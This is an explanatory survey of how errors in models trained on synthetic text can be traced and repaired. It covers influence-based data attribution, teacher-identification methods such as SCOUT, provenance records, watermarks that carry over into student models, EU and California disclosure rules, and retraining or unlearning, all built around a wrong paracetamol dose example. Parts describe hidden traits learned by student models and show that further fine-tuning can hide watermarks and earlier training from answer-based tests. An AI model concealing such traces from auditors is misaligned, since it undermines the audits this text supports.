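Paraphrasing makes it harder to trace what a model learned back to its training documents. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. They measured recall, the share of those documents that a method ranked at the top. As the number of differently worded documents per fact rose from one to 50, recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC, both influence methods. BM25, a keyword-search method, did well throughout, but the invented facts contained distinctive words that made them easy to match.

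Yu and colleagues attribute much of the problem to averaging over whole documents when only a few tokens state the fact. The standard loss also gives little weight to tokens the model has learned well, because the gradient for a token with probability p contains a factor of 1 − p, which is only 0.01 when p is 0.99. Removing this factor and averaging only the highest-scoring tokens raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

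They also tested the first of these changes by deleting the highest-ranked documents from another data set and retraining the model. Factual accuracy fell by 8% when the original version of TRAK was used to rank the documents and by 40% with the improved version, so the improved version was much better at finding the documents that affected accuracy. The main comparison of methods took about 2,400 GPU-hours, although its data sets were tiny compared with a typical domain corpus.

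Values and biases are harder to trace than facts because no particular words express them. *Concept Influence* (2026) tested a model trained partly on malicious text by asking it about getting revenge. Standard influence functions traced its answer to documents about topics such as tax relief and food. Searching for documents that influenced the model's internal representation of the trait itself led to more relevant subjects, including crime and conspiracy theories.

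Even an accurate score for each document could mislead when an error is spread over thousands of paraphrases. Suppose that 5,000 documents give a wrong dose and 2,000 give the right one. A student that matches its data gives the wrong dose 71.4% of the time, and deleting one wrong document lowers this by only 0.004 percentage points, so each document seems almost harmless. Adding up these effects suggests that deleting 3,001 wrong documents would reduce the error rate to about 59%. The rate would actually fall just below 50%, and the student's greedy answer would change from wrong to right. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) notes that summing individual scores mismeasures the effect of groups in general.

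For a widely repeated error, a more useful method is to delete all the documents that make the same claim and retrain a small student. Text matching can find many of these documents, and a provenance record can identify others that came from the same prompt or source but are worded differently.

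## How to establish which model wrote the data

An auditor who finds a suspicious mistake in a student model may not know which model wrote its training text, since developers often don't disclose this. The auditor can look for signs of the teacher in the student's behaviour, which is called teacher attribution. This doesn't require the developer's help, but it can at best identify the teacher. To find the faulty documents, the auditor needs records made when the text was generated.

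### Sentence patterns

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained each GPT-2 student on text from one of five open models, then tried to identify the teacher from the student's output. The teacher was always one of these five models, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

The obvious methods for identifying a student's teacher failed. Students did not reliably share more words with their own teacher than with the other candidates, and a test based on this similarity performed barely better than chance. Teachers did not reliably predict their own students' text best either.

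Grammar was more informative. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the patient takes a tablet" became article, noun, verb, article, noun. They trained a simple classifier on the most common sequences of four parts of speech in the teachers' text. The classifier identified the right teacher for about 50% to 70% of the students' texts, depending on the task. The accuracies in the paper's table differ slightly from those in its text, but all are far above 20%. On general instructions, sequences of actual words worked about as well.

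The classifier always picks one of the five candidates, even if the real teacher is not among them. Wadhwa and colleagues also warn that further training could weaken the patterns, and that teachers trained on the same data may share them.

### SCOUT

SCOUT, the method proposed in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, also uses parts of speech but can decline to name a teacher. It needs only text. The student and the candidate teachers answer the same prompts, and SCOUT counts the sequences of three, four and five parts of speech in each answer. It averages each candidate's counts into a profile and discards the 15% of patterns that vary least between candidates. It then measures the distance between the student's answers and each profile.

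These distances are not directly comparable, because a candidate with an ordinary style is close to everyone. SCOUT therefore calculates

Z = (d − μ)/σ

where d is the student's average distance from a candidate, μ is the other candidates' average distance from the same candidate, and σ is the spread of those distances. Suppose that a student is 0.30 from candidate A and 0.32 from candidate B. The other candidates are on average 0.31 from A, with a spread of 0.05, and 0.40 from B, with a spread of 0.04. Z is then −0.2 for A and −2 for B, so B is the likelier teacher although A is nearer. SCOUT names the candidate with the lowest Z, but only if its lead over the next candidate exceeds a threshold set on other students.

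The researchers tested SCOUT on twelve public models that other groups had developed from DeepSeek's students of R1. Ten of the twelve had gone through further training without any new text from R1. With each of four sets of prompts, SCOUT picked R1 out of ten candidates for all twelve models. It did not pick R1 for the two base models that had never trained on R1's text. With just five mathematical prompts, it was right for an average of 10.7 of the twelve.

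SCOUT had to choose a candidate in that test. To see whether it could also decline to choose, the researchers trained 19 small students on mathematics and 19 on conversation, with four candidate teachers for each student. SCOUT identified the teacher of 18 mathematics students and 15 conversation students. When the researchers removed the real teacher from the candidates, SCOUT did not name a teacher for any of the 38 students.

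SCOUT's accuracy dropped sharply when the list of candidate teachers included several models from the same family. This is a problem if one version of a model gets a dose wrong and the next version gets it right. Further fine-tuning can also keep SCOUT from detecting an earlier teacher, so the student may have trained on a candidate's text even if SCOUT identifies no teacher.

### Comparing a student with its earlier version

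*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* compares the student with a reference model, usually the version from before the suspected training. Each candidate writes answers to a set of prompts, and the score is

score = average log P(student) − average log P(reference)

where P is the probability that each model gives to the tokens of the candidate's answer. Training on a teacher's text should raise the student's probabilities for that teacher's answers more than for anyone else's. Subtracting the reference matters because some candidates write text that any model finds easy to predict. Without this step, the method never identified two of the three teachers in a controlled test. With it, the method identified the teacher of all 19 students, and in a further experiment it did so after a student had trained on only 32 examples.

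The researchers then tested seven released models, six from DeepSeek and one from another group, all trained on R1's text. The method chose R1 from ten candidates every time. But when they scored only R1's final answers, without the reasoning text, accuracy fell to zero. Companies that hide their models' reasoning therefore make this kind of audit harder. Reasoning text isn't always necessary, since the method also identified students of Llama 3.3, which is not a reasoning model.

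Deciding whether the teacher was on the list at all was harder. A threshold that gave the right decision in 85.5% of the controlled cases was right in only 53.6% of cases with the released models. When the researchers set the threshold without examples from a student's real teacher and then removed that teacher from the list, the method wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

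The method also requires token probabilities and a suitable reference model. In the SCOUT study's mathematical tests, the method identified R1 for all twelve models when the reference was the original base model, but for only three when the reference had already been trained on R1's text.

### Tracing single sentences

In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) start with a known teacher and examine where each sentence of the student's reasoning comes from. They have the trained student answer new questions, then calculate each sentence's probability under the teacher, the student before training and the student after training. They use the geometric mean of the sentence's token probabilities so that long sentences do not automatically score lower.

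| Pattern | Classification |
|---|---|
| All three probabilities are close | Shared |
| The teacher's is much higher than the untrained student's | Teacher |
| The untrained student's is much higher than the teacher's | Student |
| Those two are close, but the trained student's differs | Boosted |

In three released models, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output on average. Teacher sentences were most common near the start, where the models analysed the question and planned an answer. In the smaller models, boosted sentences were more common in wrong answers than in right ones. Training on a teacher's text can therefore bring out bad habits the student already had.

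This method comes closer to tracing an error, but averaging over a sentence can hide a wrong number. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens, and both the teacher and the untrained student give 19 of them a probability of 0.9. The last token is a wrong dose, and the teacher gives it a probability of 0.9 while the student gives it 0.01. The geometric means for the sentence are 0.90 and 0.72, although the teacher is 90 times as likely to write the wrong dose. An auditor looking for factual errors should compare the two models' probabilities for the tokens that state the facts.

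### What a teacher's name does not reveal

Identifying a teacher does not show which of the student's errors came from it. SCOUT identifies a teacher by the writing style the student inherited, but a student with R1's sentence patterns may have learned a wrong drug dose earlier, from a web page. A student may also have several teachers. One model in the SCOUT study had trained on text from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and resembled both, and sentence patterns cannot show which of them supplied a particular fact.

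Identifying the teacher is still useful because the auditor then knows which model to test. If the teacher repeatedly gives the same unusual wrong dose as the student, it is more likely that the student inherited the error, but proving it requires control students.

### What a provenance record should contain

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating synthetic data from private records, recommends tracking where each dataset came from and how its developers made it. This is partly because a developer might otherwise train a model on synthetic text and test it on the real records behind that text, which would inflate the results. Tracking whole datasets is enough to prevent this, but finding a single faulty claim requires a record for each document.

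| Field | Example | What it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Model and exact version | Generator 3.1, March release | Errors specific to one version |
| Prompt, with any examples in it | Prompt 17, version 2 | Errors that the prompt introduced |
| Source document and its version | Guideline 204, second edition | Errors copied from the source |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, length limit, random seed | Truncated or unusual text |
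| Filters and their verdicts | Accepted by judge B | Errors that a filter let through |
| Later edits | Paraphrased by model C | Errors added after generation |
| Parent documents and datasets | Document 88,412 in corpus 1.3 | Copies and rewrites elsewhere |

A developer also needs a log of the dataset versions used to train each student model. With only the document records, an auditor could find the error but not the models trained on it.

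Storing a record of how each document was generated costs little compared with generating it, since thousands of documents can share one entry for a prompt or a source. The information is hard to reconstruct later because a company may have withdrawn the model version, and the same prompt can produce different text each time.

### Tracing a wrong dose

Suppose a clinician notices that a student model recommends 50 milligrams of paracetamol per kilogram, instead of 15, for a child's single dose. A text search finds the wrong figure in 640 of the million documents in the synthetic corpus.

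Their records show that 600 came from the same source document, which has a misprint in a table. The other 40 had no source, but all used a prompt with a worked example that someone had copied from that table. The developer now checks every document with the same source or prompt.

| Search | Documents checked | Containing the wrong dose | Newly found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | 640 | 640 | 640 |
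| Same source document | 900 | 850 | 250 |
| Same prompt | 2,000 | 110 | 70 |

The total is 960, and the text search missed a third of them. Some of those it missed state the dose in other words, for example by saying that a 10-kilogram child can take 500 milligrams. The developer had to check fewer than 3,000 documents instead of a million.

The developer next looks for copies. Another team had turned part of the corpus into exam questions, and the parent field shows that 75 of them were based on faulty documents. The training log lists the students. One trained on the corpus and another on the exam questions. A third trained on neither, but it did train on text the first student wrote, so it may have learned the dose indirectly. A fourth trained on a version of the corpus from before the faulty source was added, so the developer can give it a lower priority.

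The developer can use the records to find which students were exposed to the error, but still has to test each one to see whether it learned the error. The records also won't help the developer find a wrong dose that the generator produced independently from memory in different wording, or a student trained by an outsider who downloaded the corpus and kept no log.

### Watermarks that survive training

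A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in generated text. In one common scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a number R between 0 and 1 for each possible next token. The model then writes the token with the highest value of

R^(1/p)

where p is the token's probability. Suppose "cold" and "chilly" each have a probability of 0.5, and their numbers are 0.6 and 0.9. The values are 0.36 and 0.81, so the model writes "chilly". With other preceding words the numbers would differ, and each word would still win about half the time. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can check whether the text contains too many tokens with high numbers.

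A watermark can be added only where the model has more than one plausible next word. If the probabilities in the example were 0.99 and 0.01, the values would be 0.60 and 0.00003, and the key would make practically no difference to the choice. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that its watermark is sparser in factual passages for this reason. A drug dose may therefore carry almost no watermark, although the prose around it is watermarked.

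A student that trains on watermarked text can pick up a slight preference for the tokens the watermark's key favours. Researchers call such a watermark radioactive. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained small students on about 2,000 to 2,400 watermarked solutions to mathematical problems. They fed the solutions back into each student and recorded its most likely token at each position. They counted each context only once because, as *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) points out, a model may just repeat a watermarked token it has read.

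All three watermarks tested left clear traces, including SynthID, which Google uses in Gemini. For TextSeal, the probability of such a strong result by chance was below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But the conditions were favourable, because all the solutions carried the watermark and the testers had both the training text and access to the student's predictions.

In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) developed a test that needs only the student's answers. They calculate how training on these answers would change the parameters of a separate small model. They do the same for text that the teacher wrote with the real watermark key and with 999 decoy keys, then remove the changes that unmarked models also produce. If the real key matches the student better than every decoy does, the chance of a false alarm is one in 1,000.

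At that strict level, the test detected 79% of 1,200 students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. An older method that counts favoured tokens detected 29% and 1.3% in the same two cases. Most of the missed students had failed to learn the mathematics.

The test has several limits that matter for a domain corpus:

- It did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training text carried the watermark. It detected over 90% of students once the share reached 75%, with a false alarm rate of 1%.
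- With the same false alarm rate, it detected 83% of a group of mathematics students from their answers to mathematical questions, but only 1% from ordinary conversation.
- Reinforcement learning hardly affected it. Further fine-tuning on unmarked reasoning text reduced detection to the level of chance.

Other kinds of mark also reach students. *MarkTune* (2025) builds a watermark into the teacher's parameters. A student of the same size kept most of it, with detection falling from 98.2% to 91.6%, but the experiment did not include smaller students. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) plants odd associations in the teacher's reasoning, such as "x137 = 666", and tests the student for them. Five questions were enough to detect the mark in most cases. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), a mark reached students that were trained only on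 the teacher's scores for their answers, not on its text.

Watermarks have become more common since August 2026, when European rules on marking AI-generated text took effect. That month, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID. The watermark shows only that Claude probably helped to write a text. It contains no information about the user or conversation, so an auditor cannot use it to trace a wrong dose to its prompt or source. A complete rewrite by another model removes the watermark.

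### How well datasets document their origins

According to *OpenDataArena* (2025), most new open fine-tuning datasets are reworked versions of older ones or come from stronger teacher models, and very few are entirely new.

In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to reconstruct these connections from dataset pages, papers, code repositories and blogs. They started with 83 influential datasets and ended with 430, connected by 971 links. Experts reviewed the links that the agents had low confidence in.

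Li and colleagues' best evidence that faults spread from older datasets to newer ones concerns test questions. A model trained on a test's questions will score too well on that test. They found test questions in 19 datasets. One of these, Caco-1.3M, contained 38% of the problems in the mathematics test Omni-Math. The problems came from older datasets that Caco-1.3M's developers had used; the developers had not added the test themselves. A wrong drug dose could spread the same way, and it would be harder to notice because there is no published list of wrong doses to search for.

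*RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) describes similar work on datasets for reinforcement learning. Their documentation gave limited information on origins, and tracing them took several rounds of laborious checking. The tracing led back to five main sources. Later datasets had reused a substantial part of two of these sources without clear attribution.

These audits mapped links between datasets, so it remains unclear how often a dataset fails to name its generator. Even a complete map of these links would not include the prompts or source documents.

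### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain, and it covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. For synthetic data, providers must name any general-purpose models on the market that generated it. If they used another model, such as an unreleased one of their own, they must describe it and, in some cases, its training data. They do not have to disclose the exact mix of data, and they report the total amount only as one of three broad ranges.

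The duty to publish a summary has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A company that modifies someone else's model has to publish a summary only if the change is large enough to make the company a provider itself, so many specialised medical or legal models may have no summary.

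California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to generative AI systems available to the public in the state. According to Chambers' legal guide *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data that addresses twelve topics. One topic is whether they used synthetic data. Developers may describe the synthetic data's purpose, but this item does not require them to name the model that generated it.

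xAI sued in December 2025 to block California's AI training data law, AB 2013. It argued in its complaint that its training data are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A federal judge refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law during the case, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI appealed, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy wrote in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that it expected a decision later in 2026.

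Neither law would make it possible to trace the wrong paracetamol dose.

| Question | EU summary | AB 2013 | Full provenance record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the student train on synthetic text? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which model wrote it? | Usually the name | Not required | Name and version |
| Which prompt and source document? | No | No | Yes |
| Which documents may contain the dose? | No | No | Yes |
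| Which other students used them? | Only if they used a large public dataset that the summaries list | Not reliably | Yes, for students in the log |

The European summary could still help at the start of an investigation. If a hospital learns that a particular generator gets a dose wrong, it can look up which models' summaries list that generator and test those models first. But the summary would not show how many medical documents the generator wrote.

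### Recalling an error from a trained model

Deleting faulty documents does not change students that have already trained on them. The quickest remedy is to correct the student's answers without changing the student. A developer can add the official dose to the prompt or have a program compare every recommended dose with a drug database. This can protect patients within hours, but only in the developer's own service, because downloaded copies of the model still contain the error.

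Retraining is the most thorough remedy. The developer takes a copy of the student saved before it was trained on the faulty text and trains that copy on a repaired corpus. The result depends on how many of the faulty documents the developer has found. Suppose the corpus in the example also has 400 documents with the right dose, and the student's output matches the proportions in its training text.

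| Repair before retraining | Wrong documents | Right documents | Wrong with sampled decoding | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 960 | 400 | 71% | wrong |
| Add 1,000 correct documents | 960 | 1,400 | 41% | right |
| Delete what the text search found | 320 | 400 | 44% | right |
| Delete everything the records found | 0 | 400 | 0% | right |
| Correct everything the records found | 0 | 1,360 | 0% | right |

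A test with greedy decoding would miss the errors left by a repair based only on the text search.

Retraining can require much less computation than the original project. Generating the answers took nearly all the computing time in *MedPsy*'s main run, so repairing a few hundred documents and repeating only the training would take roughly 250 GPU hours. Retraining requires far more computation if the faulty text was part of general pretraining. Every later student that learned from the first one also needs testing and perhaps retraining. If the base model already had the error, retraining on a corpus that doesn't mention the dose would leave the error in place, which is a reason to correct the faulty documents instead of deleting them.

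A cheaper option is to fine-tune the existing student on correct answers. Recent training tends to affect a model more than its share of the total text suggests, so this may take far fewer documents than the table implies. But the student may learn the right dose only for questions that resemble the new examples. For example, it might give the correct dose per kilogram when asked and still recommend 500 milligrams for a 10-kilogram child.

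Developers can also try to remove the error directly, which researchers call unlearning. One way is to reverse the usual training step so that it lowers the probability of the wrong dose instead of raising it. This does not teach the student the right dose, and it can also alter the student's answers about related facts, such as correct doses of other drugs, so the developer usually has to train on correct text as well.

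It is difficult to confirm that an error is gone rather than hidden. In Chang and colleagues' watermark experiments, after students were further fine-tuned on unmarked reasoning text, a test based on their answers detected only 3% of the students, at a setting where chance alone would give 5%. A test that used the models' predictions on the original training text still detected 92%. A watermark differs from a medical fact, but the result shows that later training can remove the outward signs of earlier training and leave its effects in the parameters. The hidden owl preference in Vo and colleagues' students is a similar case.

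After any of these remedies, the developer should ask about the dose in many ways, using different system prompts and sampled decoding. By the 3/n rule, 300 sampled answers without a wrong dose suggest an error rate below 1% for questions of that kind. The developer should repeat the test whenever anyone fine-tunes the student again, because later training could bring a hidden error back.
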